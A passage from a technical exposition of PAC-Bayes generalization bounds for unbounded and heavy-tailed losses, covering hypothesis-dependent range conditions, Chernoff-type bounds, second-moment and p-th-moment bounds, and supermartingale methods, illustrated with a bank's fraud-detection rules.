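Hoeffding's lemma gives a smaller bound with less work. Since the loss of h lies in an interval of length K(h), the exponent is at most λ²K(h)²/(8n), a quarter of the self-bounding argument's bound. Even without its last simplification, the self-bounding argument gives a constant of at least 1/3, compared with 1/8 here. The journal version of *PAC-Bayes Unleashed* (Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues, 2021) uses Hoeffding's lemma instead, but applies it to the interval from −K(h) to K(h), which is twice as long as necessary, so the constant stays at 1/2. When all hypotheses share one range, this larger constant doubles the gap at the best λ.

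The theorem also requires the prior and posterior to have the same support, which would exclude a posterior that puts weight on only two of the bank's four rules. The change-of-measure inequality does not need this restriction.

### An average over the prior

The last term of the bound averages an exponential of K(h)² over the prior and does not involve the posterior. The hypotheses with the largest ranges can therefore dominate the average even if they have zero probability under the posterior.

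Suppose three of the bank's rules have a threshold of $200 and the fourth has a threshold of $5,000. The prior gives each rule probability 1/4, and the posterior again puts 0.6 and 0.4 on two of the $200 rules. With n = 1,000, D = 3.71 and Hoeffding's constant of 1/8, the gap at the best λ is $176. If the fourth rule also had a $200 threshold, the gap would be $8.61. Cutting the fourth rule's prior probability to one in a million still leaves a gap of about $58.

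With infinitely many rules, the average can be infinite. If the prior on thresholds is an exponential distribution with mean $50, then E_P[exp(λ²K(h)²/(8n))] is infinite for every positive λ, even though a threshold above $1,000 has a prior probability of about two in a billion. A finite average requires K(h) to have tails no heavier than Gaussian under the prior. HYPE requires light tails under the prior, which the analyst controls, instead of assuming that the data have light tails.

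One remedy is to use a prior concentrated on plausible hypotheses. Haddouche and colleagues split the sample in two, train a prior on each half, and use it in the bound for the other half. This clearly tightened the bound in a synthetic classification problem. The loss in that problem was 0 or 1, so the experiment did not test the effect on K(h).

### Linear regression

In linear regression with absolute error, the triangle inequality supplies K. If inputs have norm at most B and outputs are at most C in absolute value, then

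|⟨w,x⟩ − y| ≤ B‖w‖ + C = K(w).

Take a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance ω² on each of d weights. Its density falls like exp(−‖w‖²/(2ω²)), while the exponential in the theorem grows like exp(λ²B²‖w‖²/(2n)). The average is therefore finite only if

ω² < n/(λ²B²).

Hoeffding's constant would allow four times this variance. Under the prior, the prediction for an input of norm B has standard deviation ωB, which the condition requires to be below √n/λ. With λ = √n, the limit is 1 in the units of the loss, so for house prices in dollars the standard deviation must be less than one dollar. A smaller λ relaxes the limit but increases D/λ.

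A narrow prior also raises the KL divergence. For a Gaussian posterior centred at ŵ, the divergence is at least ‖ŵ‖²/(2ω²), so it contributes more than λB²‖ŵ‖²/(2n) to the gap. The theorem would give a term of λB²‖ŵ‖²/(2n) if the loss had the same range, B‖ŵ‖, for every hypothesis.

Write ω² = τn/(λ²B²) with τ between 0 and 1. For d ≥ 6, Haddouche and colleagues obtain the gap

(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ))/λ + λC²/(2n(1−τ)) + (d/λ)·[ ln(1 + λC·√(τ/(2(1−τ)n))) + ½ ln(1/(1−τ)) ].

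For fixed τ, the last term grows in proportion to the number of weights.

They evaluated this bound on synthetic data with d = 10 and d = 50. They drew each coordinate of the inputs and of a hidden weight vector w* from a Gaussian with standard deviation 5, truncated to [−10, 10]. The target was √⟨w*,x⟩, so B and C both equal 10√d. The square root is undefined when the inner product is negative, as it is for roughly half of the inputs, and the paper gives no rule for these cases. The prior had τ = 1/2, the posterior was a Gaussian around the fitted weights, and they chose its variance and α to minimise the bound.

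The bound was larger in the higher dimension. Haddouche and colleagues warn that it might not be tight, because no linear predictor fits a square root well and the risk itself may be large. But the penalty is also large. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the best α on their grid is 1/4 when the posterior equals the prior. Even though the KL divergence is then zero, the penalty is 2.9 for d = 10 and 16.1 for d = 50. The average output, which is also the average loss from always predicting zero, is about 6 for d = 10 and 10 for d = 50. The penalty alone exceeds that loss for d = 50, so the bound is vacuous at that sample size.

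Haddouche and colleagues also chose α after seeing the data, from as many as 17 values, so D must include an extra ln 17, about 2.8, for the bound to be valid. Germain and colleagues had computed a numerical PAC-Bayes bound for an unbounded problem in 2016, although Haddouche and colleagues believed theirs was the first.

*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* removes much of the penalty by first subtracting |y|, the loss from predicting zero, from the loss of each hypothesis. The difference is at most B‖w‖ in absolute value, so C drops out of the exponential. The average of |y| needs its own bound, but it is an ordinary average of a bounded quantity, so this adds only C√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With the same λ and τ as above, the gap falls from 2.9 to 1.1 for d = 10 and from 16.1 to 3.1 for d = 50.

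The 2026 paper also improves the dependence on dimension from d to √d by choosing λ = √n/(Bω√(d+1)), which corresponds to τ = 1/(d+1). With D′ = KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ), the two choices of τ compare as follows, leaving out the term for |y|:

| Choice of τ | Gap, in units of Bω/√n |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | √2·(D′ + 0.35d) |
| 1/(d+1) | at most √(d+1)·(D′ + 1/2) |

The second choice removes the added multiple of d but multiplies the KL divergence by √(d+1). It is better only when D′ is below about √d/2. At 95% confidence with 50 weights, τ = 1/2 is at least as good for every posterior. With 1,000 weights, τ = 1/2 is better once D′ exceeds about 16.

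### Softening large losses

Haddouche and colleagues also control the exponential by reducing large losses before computing the bound. They use a softening function ψ that leaves values up to 1 unchanged, never decreases, and satisfies ψ(x) ≤ x above 1. Given a threshold s, the softened loss is s·ψ(ℓ(h,z)/s). The simplest choice, ψ(x) = min(x,1), caps every loss at s. Another sets ψ(x) = 2√x − 1 for x > 1, so that very large losses still count for more than moderately large ones.

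The softened loss satisfies HYPE with range s·ψ(K(h)/s). If ψ cuts losses off at s, this range is at most s, and the exponential average is finite for any prior. The true risk may exceed the softened risk, however, so the bound needs a correction:

E_Q[K(h)·1{K(h) ≥ s}],

where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Unlike the exponential, the correction is an average over the posterior. If the bank uses s = $201, the correction is zero, because the posterior gives no weight to the $5,000 rule. The gap falls from $176 to $8.66.

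The correction is crude when the posterior puts weight on rules with a wide loss range. A weight of 0.01 on the $5,000 rule adds $50, however rarely that rule loses more than $201, because the derivation replaces the probability of a loss above s with 1. The derivation also adds all of K(h), although K(h) − s would be enough, since the softened loss is at least s whenever the true loss exceeds s.

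A corollary in the 2020 version uses Markov's inequality to bound this probability by K(h)²/s². It assumes that one constant M₃ bounds E_Q[K(h)³] for every posterior Q. If that includes posteriors concentrated on a single hypothesis, K(h) cannot exceed the cube root of M₃, and the loss is bounded. The corollary is therefore useful only for a restricted family of posteriors. Haddouche and colleagues leave the best choice of ψ open. A later section covers truncation when K is unknown.

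### Scales that vary with the hypothesis

The range is one way to describe how much a hypothesis's loss varies. Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, work with the whole cumulant function of each hypothesis,

Λ_h(t) = ln E[exp(t(R(h) − ℓ(h,z)))], with t = λ/n.

The central tool is the Cramér transform, Λ*_h(a) = sup_{t ≥ 0} (ta − Λ_h(t)). Chernoff's inequality bounds the probability that R(h) − r(h) is at least a by exp(−nΛ*_h(a)). The transform therefore converts a deviation in dollars into a measure of how unlikely it is for that hypothesis. For example, a $10 deviation may be ordinary for one hypothesis and almost impossible for another.

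The proof has four steps:

1. Apply the transform to the observed deviation. The probability that nΛ*_h(R(h) − r(h)) is at least c is at most e^(−c), whatever the hypothesis.
2. It follows that the expectation of exp((n−1)Λ*_h(R(h) − r(h))) is at most n. The factor n−1 is necessary because with n in its place the tail bound no longer guarantees a finite expectation.
3. Use (n−1)Λ*_h(R(h) − r(h)) as the function in the change-of-measure inequality, and apply Markov's inequality. With probability at least 1−δ, its average under every posterior is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ).
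4. By definition, Λ*_h(a) is at least ta − Λ_h(t) for every t. Substitute this and rearrange.

The result holds for all posteriors and all t simultaneously:

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[r(h)] + inf_t { (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/((n−1)t) + E_Q[Λ_h(t)]/t }.

The analyst can choose t after seeing the data, without using a grid, by accepting an extra ln n term in the bound. For the sub-Gaussian bank example with σ = $20, the gap is $2.92, slightly below the $3.05 from n equal slices but above the $2.24 from infinitely many. With a KL divergence of 100, the gap is $9.38, which is smaller than the gap from any of the slicing methods.

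The more important change is that the posterior now averages the cumulant functions, where the HYPE theorem averages an exponential over the prior. If each hypothesis has its own variance proxy σ(h)², the gap is

√( 2·E_Q[σ(h)²]·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(n−1) ).

Under HYPE, Hoeffding's lemma gives σ(h) = K(h)/2. The bank's gap is then $14.58 with no softening, and a weight of 0.01 on the $5,000 rule raises it only to $39. In linear regression, the limit on the prior's variance disappears, because (B‖w‖ + C)² has a finite average under any Gaussian posterior. (Supermartingale bounds, which come later, reach a posterior average of K(h)² by another route.)

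This also changes which posterior minimises the bound. In the HYPE theorem, K affects only a term that is constant in Q, so the minimiser is still the Gibbs posterior. If Λ_h(t) is at most a known function ψ(h,t), the minimiser of Casado and colleagues' bound at fixed t is

Q(h) ∝ P(h)·exp( −(n−1)·[t·r(h) + ψ(h,t)] ).

Hypotheses with more variable losses receive less weight. With ψ(h,t) = t²K(h)²/8 and t = 0.001 per dollar, a rule with a $500 range is weighted as if its average loss were $26.25 higher than that of an otherwise identical rule with a $200 range.

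Casado and colleagues connect this extra term with standard regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ has squared norm at most G, and the loss at θ = 0 is the same for every observation. They use the bound Λ_θ(t) ≤ 2Gt²‖θ‖², which leads to a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Their printed gap, √(2G·E_Q[‖θ‖²]·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(n−1)), is half of what that bound implies, but its constant is correct because Hoeffding's lemma gives the tighter bound Gt²‖θ‖²/2. The gradient assumption suits linear classifiers with bounded inputs. In a deep network, the gradient for one layer grows with the weights of the others, so a single G exists only if something restricts the weights.

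A second example assumes that Λ_θ(t) is at most κt²/2 times the expected squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how strongly small changes to the input alter the loss. The corresponding penalty is input-gradient regularisation. The assumption allows unbounded inputs and holds, for example, when the data are Gaussian.

The experiments trained a small version of the InceptionV3 image classifier, with about 1.8 million parameters, on CIFAR10. Casado and colleagues compared networks with ordinary training, with a penalty on the squared weights, and with randomly shuffled labels, as well as a network with all weights at zero. They estimated the variance and gradients on the test images:

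| Network | Test accuracy | Test log loss | Variance of log loss | Parameter norm | Squared input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3% | 0.65 | 3.58 | 304 | 839 |
| Penalty on weights | 86.6% | 0.49 | 2.21 | 200 | 519 |
| Shuffled labels | 10.1% | 5.52 | 12.6 | 311 | 4,112 |
| All weights zero | 10.0% | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single constant for the whole class would have to cover the network with shuffled labels, whose variance is 3.5 times that of the ordinary one. The parameter norm is a poor substitute for the variance here because it is nearly the same for both networks. The input gradient tracks the variance better, and κ ≈ 0.005 covers all the networks tested. However, nobody can check κ for every possible setting of 1.8 million weights, and the experiment compares scales without computing a bound on risk.

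### Guarantees for a single predictor

All these bounds apply to a randomised predictor, but most users deploy a single hypothesis. One solution is a bound for a single drawn hypothesis, like Alquier's in the first section. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) describes how to certify a deployed model this way. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* instead certifies the network or linear predictor whose parameters are the posterior mean w̄, and uses hypothesis-dependent boundedness to allow unbounded losses.

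For each observation, the Jensen gap is the loss at w̄ minus the average loss under Q. Its expected value on new data minus its average on the sample, Ω, is exactly what separates the two guarantees:

R(w̄) = r(w̄) + E_Q[R(w) − r(w)] + Ω.

A HYPE-style bound covers the middle term. To limit Ω, the 2026 paper assumes that the slope of the loss is bounded and changes gradually as the prediction changes. The Jensen gap is then small when the posterior is narrow. A bound on the gap's Rademacher complexity (how closely a class of functions can match random signs on the sample) limits Ω for all posterior means in a ball of fixed radius. Unlike the usual argument for convex losses, this one extends to smooth neural networks, and all the added terms vanish as n grows.

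For linear regression, the fixed radius defeats the purpose of a bound for unbounded losses. If ‖w̄‖ is at most W, every predictor the theorem covers has an absolute error of at most BW + C, so bounds for bounded losses apply. For example, suppose the loss is the Huber loss, which becomes linear at 1, with B = C = W = 1, d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. For a weight vector of norm 1, the 2026 bound gives a gap of about 0.127 at the best posterior variance, while a textbook Rademacher bound for the same predictors gives 0.038.

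The 2026 paper reports a similar pattern when comparing its bounded and unbounded versions on a classification loss, with 100,000 observations and 50 inputs. The unbounded version is tighter only for very small parameter norms, and the paper recommends the bounded version otherwise when both apply.

### A worst case for each hypothesis

HYPE requires every hypothesis to have a finite worst-case loss, which in regression normally means the data must be bounded. If the outputs contain Gaussian noise, no weight vector w has a finite K(w), so the condition excludes the regression model that Germain and colleagues used. Even bounded data may not be enough. For squared error, K(w) = (B‖w‖ + C)², so the exponent in the HYPE theorem grows like ‖w‖⁴, and the average of the exponential under a Gaussian prior is infinite for every λ. Softening or a posterior average can fix this, but both still rely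 on K.

K(h) also doesn't depend on how rarely the worst case occurs. Suppose a rule with a $5,000 threshold loses nothing on almost every payment and $5,000 on one in 100,000. Its average loss is 5 cents and the standard deviation is about $16. Hoeffding's lemma allows for a standard deviation of $2,500, and K(h) can't be made smaller because it has to cover the $5,000 loss.

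## Why a nonnegative loss needs only a moment, not a range

An upper bound on the risk R fails only when the average loss on the sample falls too far below R. If losses are nonnegative, a single loss in a sample of n can pull the average below its expected value by at most R/n. A $5,000 loss in a sample of 1,000 adds $5 to the average, but this only makes the bound more conservative.

The exponential moment has the same asymmetry. The expectation of exp(t(R − ℓ)), with t = λ/n, is finite because exp(−tℓ) lies between 0 and 1 however large the loss is. By contrast, the expectation of exp(tℓ) is infinite for every heavy-tailed loss. If the loss has a finite second moment, the exponential moment has a much tighter upper bound than the exp(λR) from the first section.

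### From the second moment to a bound

The proof starts from an inequality for x ≥ 0:

e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2.

Both sides equal 1 at x = 0. The slope of the left side is −e^(−x) and the slope of the right side is −1 + x, which is at least as large because e^(−x) ≥ 1 − x. Now set x = tℓ(h,z), take expectations, and use 1 + y ≤ e^y:

E[exp(−tℓ)] ≤ 1 − tR + t²E[ℓ²]/2 ≤ exp(−tR + t²E[ℓ²]/2).

Let M be an upper bound on E[ℓ(h,z)²] for every hypothesis. Multiplying by exp(tR) and then combining n independent observations gives

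E_S[exp(λ(R − r))] ≤ exp(λ²M/(2n)).

This is the one-sided sub-Gaussian condition from the section on light tails, with M as the variance proxy. The $1.72 gap calculated there for σ = $20 therefore applies to any nonnegative loss whose root-mean-square value is at most $20, even if its third moment is infinite.

Maurer (2003), in *A Bound on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Non-Negative Random Variables*, used this argument to bound the probability that a sum falls far below its expectation, and credited Colin McDiarmid with suggesting the proof. Maurer was unsure whether the inequality would have any interesting practical implications. In an appendix to *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, Omar Rivasplata and colleagues put the same calculation into a PAC-Bayes bound. With probability at least 1−δ,

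E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[r(h)] + D/λ + λM/(2n).

The best λ is √(2nD/M), which gives a gap of √(2MD/n). As before, choosing λ after seeing the data requires a grid or slices, which loosens the bound.

The earlier rule, which loses $5,000 on one payment in 100,000 and nothing on the others, has a second moment of 250 squared dollars. If none of the bank's rules has a larger second moment, then with D = 3.71 and n = 1,000 the gap is $1.36. Hoeffding's lemma, with a range of $5,000, gives $215.

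### Averaging the second moment over the posterior

Rivasplata and colleagues define M as the largest second moment of the loss over all hypotheses, and remark that M is finite for sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential losses. For such losses, each hypothesis has a finite second moment, but the maximum over the class can be infinite, as in linear regression with unrestricted weights.

The proof can avoid the maximum. Write m(h) for the second moment of hypothesis h, and apply the change-of-measure inequality to λ(R(h) − r(h)) − λ²m(h)/(2n). The expected exponential of this quantity is at most 1 for every h, so the gap becomes

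D/λ + λE_Q[m(h)]/(2n).

Hypotheses with no weight in the posterior no longer affect the bound. In the regression model with Gaussian errors of variance v, the squared error has second moment m = 3v². The exact calculation in the section on light tails gave a variance proxy of 2v², so using the second moment makes the gap about 22% larger. However, the analyst no longer has to assume Gaussian errors, only an upper limit on m(h).

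The posterior average also improves the bound for bounded losses. If ℓ lies between 0 and C, then ℓ² ≤ Cℓ, so m(h) ≤ C·R(h). Substituting this and collecting the risk on the left gives, for λ < 2n/C,

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ ( E_Q[r(h)] + D/λ ) / ( 1 − λC/(2n) ).

The bank in the first section had a $500 payment limit, an average observed cost of 80 cents, and a bound of $22.30. With λ fixed in advance at 1.7, the new formula gives $5.19 from the same data and assumption. The improvement comes from using the low average cost, which Hoeffding's lemma does not use.

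Maurer gives the corresponding comparison for a single average. If the analyst knows only that M ≤ C², the second-moment inequality is weaker than Hoeffding's by a factor of four in the exponent. If the expected loss R is below a quarter of the range C, the bound M ≤ C·R makes the second-moment inequality stronger than Hoeffding's. For identically distributed losses, Bernstein's inequality is slightly stronger than the second-moment inequality because it uses the variance, M − R², instead of M. The difference is small when most of the second moment comes from rare large losses, because R² is then small compared with M.

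A uniform M also gives the constant K that Zhang and colleagues had to estimate by simulation, because their condition holds with K = M/2 for every t > 0. The condition holds for each hypothesis separately, which avoids the problem with averaging over the prior.

### How much risk a sample can hide

The bound is close to the best possible for someone who knows only M. Suppose a loss equals s with probability q and is zero otherwise. If q = ln(1/δ)/n, then a sample of n observations contains no losses at all with probability

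(1 − q)^n ≈ e^(−nq) = δ.

A second moment of M means that s = √(M/q), so the risk is

qs = √(Mq) = √(M ln(1/δ)/n).

If every loss in the sample is zero, we can't tell this loss from one that never occurs. Any bound computed only from the data and M must therefore be at least about as large as this loss's risk, or it will fail too often. For a single rule chosen in advance, the second-moment bound is √2 times that risk. With √M = $20, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the loss is $365 on about 0.3% of payments, so its risk is $1.09 and the bound is $1.55.

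At high confidence, most of the factor √2 is necessary. Suppose the loss occurs often enough that the number of occurrences is roughly Gaussian, but rarely enough that R² is negligible compared with M. Then, with probability δ, the average falls short of the risk by at least z√(M/n), where z is the corresponding Gaussian quantile. For δ equal to one in a million, z is 4.75, and the bound has 5.26 in place of z.

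The KL term is needed for a similar reason. Suppose each of L rules has its own rare loss, which occurs with probability ln(L/δ)/n, independently of the others. Each rare loss is absent from the sample with probability δ/L, so the chance that at least one rule shows no loss in the sample is about δ. An analyst who picks such a rule takes on a hidden risk of √(M ln(L/δ)/n). With a uniform prior and all the posterior weight on that rule, D = ln(L/δ), so the bound is again √2 times the hidden risk.

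### Losses with infinite variance

Some losses have a finite mean but an infinite second moment. In *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, Aminian (2026) assumes only a finite moment of order p, with p between 1 and 2, and obtains bounds, including PAC-Bayes bounds, that shrink like n^(−(p−1)/p). Aminian applies the results to the Gibbs posterior and to learning algorithms that add noise at each step.

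The only change to the proof is in the starting inequality. For x ≥ 0 and 1 < p ≤ 2,

e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x^p/p.

The two sides agree at zero, and the right side minus the left has slope x^(p−1) + e^(−x) − 1. This is never negative: below x = 1, x^(p−1) is at least x and e^(−x) is at least 1 − x, and above it x^(p−1) is already at least 1. If M_p is an upper bound on E[ℓ^p], the same steps as before give

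E_S[exp(λ(R − r))] ≤ exp( λ^p·M_p/(p·n^(p−1)) ),

and the gap in the PAC-Bayes bound at the best λ is

M_p^(1/p) · ( pD/((p−1)n) )^((p−1)/p).

At p = 2 this reduces to √(2MD/n). The table shows how the gap grows for smaller p if M_p^(1/p) stays at $20 and D at 3.71:

| p | Gap on 1,000 payments | Payments needed for a gap of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.72 | 3,000 |
| 1.5 | $4.47 | 89,000 |
| 1.25 | $9.01 | 59 million |
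| 1.1 | $14.95 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |

A better proof would not improve the slow rate. If a loss has p-th moment M_p and is zero except for one large value with probability ln(1/δ)/n, the sample can contain only zeros even though the risk is M_p^(1/p)·(ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p). For one rule chosen in advance, the bound is at most 1.45 times this risk for every p. *Optimal Mean Estimation without a Variance* (2020) uses a similar construction, with large values that have probability 1/(4n), to show that no method of estimating the mean has a better rate.

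The comparison in the table holds M_p^(1/p) fixed, but for any particular loss this quantity falls as p falls. A lower moment can therefore give a smaller gap even when the variance is finite. For the loss of $5,000 on one payment in 100,000, the gap is $1.36 with p = 2, $0.52 with p = 1.5 and $0.11 with p = 1.1. As p approaches 1, the gap approaches the expected loss of $0.05, and the bound becomes R ≤ r + R, which is true of any nonnegative loss. An analyst therefore benefits from a very low moment only by already knowing almost as much as the bound is meant to establish.

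### Functions of the data other than an average

The proofs so far require the exponential moment of an average to factor into n terms. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (Eshima, Esposito and Paudice, 2026) extends the result to functions whose exponential moments do not factor this way. McDiarmid's inequality requires that changing one observation never moves the function by more than a fixed amount. The new inequality replaces this requirement with a moment condition on upward moves.

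Let f be a function of n independent observations. For each k, let D_k be the amount by which f could still rise if observation k changed and the others stayed the same. Hold the other observations fixed, take the expected value of D_k^p over observation k, and add these n expectations. If the sum is at most V whatever the data, then for every a > 0

P(f − E[f] ≥ a) ≤ exp( −((p−1)/p) · a^(p/(p−1)) / V^(1/(p−1)) ).

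Setting f = −r recovers the result for an average. Changing one loss can raise f by at most ℓ/n, so V is at most M_p/n^(p−1), and the constants match Aminian's.

The proof uses the identity ln E[e^g] − E[g] = KL(P‖P_g), where P is now the data distribution and P_g is P reweighted in proportion to e^g. Eshima and colleagues prove that if g is never positive, this divergence is at most the largest possible sum of n simpler divergences, each obtained by varying only one observation. The order-p inequality bounds each term. The usual entropy method uses the reverse divergence, KL(P_g‖P), and gives a worse constant when p < 2.

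A useful choice of f is the largest value of R(h) − r(h) over a class of hypotheses. Fix all the observations except the k-th, and let h* be the hypothesis that would have the largest gap if the k-th loss were zero. (If no hypothesis attains the maximum, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.) The actual maximum is lower by at most ℓ(h*,z_k)/n. Because h* does not depend on z_k, the p-th moment of its loss is at most M_p, so V is again at most M_p/n^(p−1). The result is that, with probability at least 1−δ, for every h at once,

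R(h) ≤ r(h) + 2𝓡 + M_p^(1/p) · ( p ln(1/δ)/((p−1)n) )^((p−1)/p),

where 𝓡 is the expected Rademacher complexity of the losses. This is not a PAC-Bayes bound, since it has no prior, but averaging both sides over Q gives a guarantee for a randomised predictor, with 𝓡 in place of the KL divergence. It covers infinite classes if 𝓡 is finite, which a bound on M_p does not ensure. Aminian's uniform bound covers finite classes.

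### Errors in the other direction

None of these results limits how far the average loss can rise above the risk. Take a loss that equals s with probability δ/n and is zero otherwise. With probability about δ it occurs in the sample, and one occurrence adds s/n to the average. If the second moment is M, then s = √(Mn/δ), so the average rises to √(M/(nδ)). Chebyshev's inequality shows that no loss with this second moment can do appreciably worse. The table compares the two directions for a single rule with √M = $20 and n = 1,000:

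| Probability δ | Upper limit on underestimation | Overestimation that one loss can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $1.55 | $2.69 |
| 0.001 | $2.35 | $19.98 |
| 0.000001 | $3.32 | $632 |

The limit on underestimation grows with the square root of ln(1/δ), while the possible overestimation grows with the square root of 1/δ.

In *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010), Olivier Catoni studied how far the empirical mean can fall from the true mean. No estimator has a smaller worst-case mean squared error than the empirical mean, and Gaussian data already attain that worst case. But its rare large errors are larger on heavy-tailed data, and the gap grows with the confidence level. *Robust Inference via Multiplier Bootstrap* (2019) restates Catoni's lower bound. For any δ up to about 0.18, there is a distribution with variance σ² for which the average of n samples misses the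 mean by at least 0.6σ/√(2nδ) with probability at least 2δ.

When the variance is infinite, one observation can matter even more. *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) proves a lower bound by giving a small probability to the values nη and −nη, a single occurrence of which moves the average by η. The same effect occurs with common distributions such as the Pareto. If P(ℓ > x) = x^(−1.5) for x ≥ 1, the mean is 3 and the variance is infinite. In a sample of 1,000, the chance that a single loss adds at least 3 to the average is about 0.6%, and the chance that it adds at least 30 is about 0.02%, so a contribution ten times larger is only about 32 times less likely. But the average can never fall more than 2 below the mean, because every loss is at least 1.

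*Stability beyond Bounded Differences* (Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues) proves inequalities for general functions, assuming only finite moments. Without a limit on one side, its bounds for infinite variance decay only polynomially. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* (Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee, 2026) bounds the generalization gap in both directions with the same exponent, (p−1)/p, if its measure of dependence between the data and the chosen hypothesis stays bounded. This result bounds the expected gap over all samples, so the gap can still be very large on a few of them.

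In *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019), Holland objects that the best earlier heavy-tailed PAC-Bayes bound for the empirical mean depends polynomially on δ, and replaces the mean with a robust estimator. For a nonnegative loss, the second-moment bound for the empirical mean already depends logarithmically on δ, so a robust estimator isn't needed just to avoid underestimating the risk.

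Overestimation matters when the bank needs a lower limit on risk, for example to show that an existing rule costs at least $1 per payment and is worth replacing. A single extreme loss could account for most of the observed cost. Comparing two rules has the same problem, because showing that a new rule is better requires an upper limit on its risk and a lower limit on the old rule's risk. Suppose both rules lose $5,000 on one payment in 100,000, but on different payments. If a sample of 1,000 includes the old rule's bad payment but not the new rule's, the old rule looks $5 worse per payment even though the two are equally good. If both rules lose the same amount on the same extreme payments, those losses cancel in the difference and the comparison is much easier.

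The upper bound also varies from sample to sample, because it includes the average observed loss. Suppose all the bank's rules lose $5,000 on the same one payment in 100,000. About 99% of samples of 1,000 contain no such payment, and the bound is then $1.36. On the remaining 1% it is at least $6.36. Both figures are valid upper limits on a risk of 5 cents, but if the bank earns $2 per payment, it can conclude that the rules make money only when the bound is $1.36.

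## Supermartingale bounds for losses with finite second moments

The second-moment bound assumes independent observations and a sample size fixed in advance. A bank that recomputes its bound as payments arrive, and stops testing once the bound is low enough, violates the assumption of a fixed sample size. The payments may also be dependent, since one successful fraud can lead to others like it. Supermartingale methods allow for both dependence and this kind of stopping, and they also give a lower bound on the risk.

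### A fair game and Ville's inequality

Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and stakes half their wealth on each toss of a fair coin. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so the expected wealth after the next toss equals the current wealth. A sequence with this property is a martingale. If the casino charges a fee on each stake, the expected wealth after the next toss is lower than the current wealth, and the sequence is a supermartingale.

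By Markov's inequality, the chance that the gambler has at least $20 after 100 tosses, or any other number fixed in advance, is at most 1 in 20. Ville's inequality gives the same bound on the chance that the wealth ever reaches $20. Haddouche and Guedj prove it by considering a gambler who stops on reaching $20. Stopping cannot raise the expected wealth above the initial dollar, so Markov's inequality applies to the wealth at the moment of stopping.

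The bank needs Ville's inequality if it looks at the data more than once. A bound that holds with probability 95% at each sample size can have a much higher than 5% chance of failing at some sample size. If the bank applies the gap √(2MD/n) to a single rule after every payment, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the bound will eventually fail, although this may take hundreds of millions of payments.

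### Subtracting the squares

To use Ville's inequality, Haddouche and Guedj need a game in which the wealth grows when the losses in the sample are unusually low. Fix a hypothesis h and a number t = λ/n, and let X_i = R(h) − ℓ(h,z_i). The expected value of X_i, given the earlier observations, is zero. A process due to Bercu and Touati (2008) multiplies the wealth at each observation by

exp( tX_i − (t²/2)·(X_i² + E[X_i² | past]) ).

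The exponent subtracts half of t² times the sum of two squares, one observed and one expected. The resulting wealth is a supermartingale because, for every real x,

exp(x − x²/2) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2.

(The logarithm of the right side minus the logarithm of the left side has a slope with the same sign as x, so the difference is smallest at x = 0, where it is zero.) Setting x = tX_i and taking expectations conditional on the past removes the middle term and leaves 1 + t²E[X_i² | past]/2. This is at most exp(t²E[X_i² | past]/2), and the expected square in the exponent cancels this factor.

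The observed square makes a bounded loss unnecessary. Since x − x²/2 is never above 1/2, one observation can multiply the wealth by at most √e, about 1.65, however extreme it is. The rest of the proof has three steps:

1. Average the wealth over the prior. Because the prior does not depend on the data, the average is still a supermartingale, and it starts at 1.
2. Apply Ville's inequality. With probability at least 1−δ, the average wealth never exceeds 1/δ.
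3. Apply the change-of-measure inequality to the logarithm of each hypothesis's wealth. At every sample size and for every posterior, the posterior average of this logarithm is at most D.

The argument works for any increments X_i(h) whose expected value, given the past, is zero. Let M_n(h) be their sum, A_n(h) the sum of their observed squares and B_n(h) the sum of their expected squares given the past. With probability at least 1−δ, for all n and all Q at once,

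|E_Q[M_n(h)]| ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ))/t + (t/2)·E_Q[A_n(h) + B_n(h)].

The 2 in ln(2/δ) pays for running the game in both directions. An upper limit on the risk needs only one direction, so D is enough. For independent observations and a nonnegative loss with second moment m(h), the two squares for one observation add up to ℓ² − 2Rℓ + m(h), which is at most ℓ² + m(h). The corollary is

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[r(h)] + D/(tn) + (t/2)·E_Q[ (1/n)Σℓ(h,z_i)² + m(h) ].

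The analyst can compute the average loss, the average squared loss and the KL divergence, or estimate them by drawing hypotheses from Q, but has to assume an upper limit on m(h), the expected squared loss on new data. For squared error, the squared loss is a fourth power, so both the data and the posterior need finite fourth moments. The conditions Haddouche and Guedj suggest, a finite variance for the data and a bounded mean and variance for the posterior, are therefore not enough.

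### The effect of one large observed loss

For a nonnegative loss, this corollary never gives a lower upper limit than the one-sided bound at the same λ, because it adds the observed squares. The addition can be large. Suppose again that all the bank's rules lose $5,000 on the same one payment in 100,000, and that the bank fixes t = 0.00545 per dollar, the best value for the one-sided bound. On 1,000 payments the gaps are:

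| Bound | Sample without the loss (99% of samples) | Sample with one such loss (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided second-moment bound | $1.36 | $1.36 |
| Haddouche and Guedj | $1.36 | $69.45 |
| Smaller constants | $1.13 | $23.83 |

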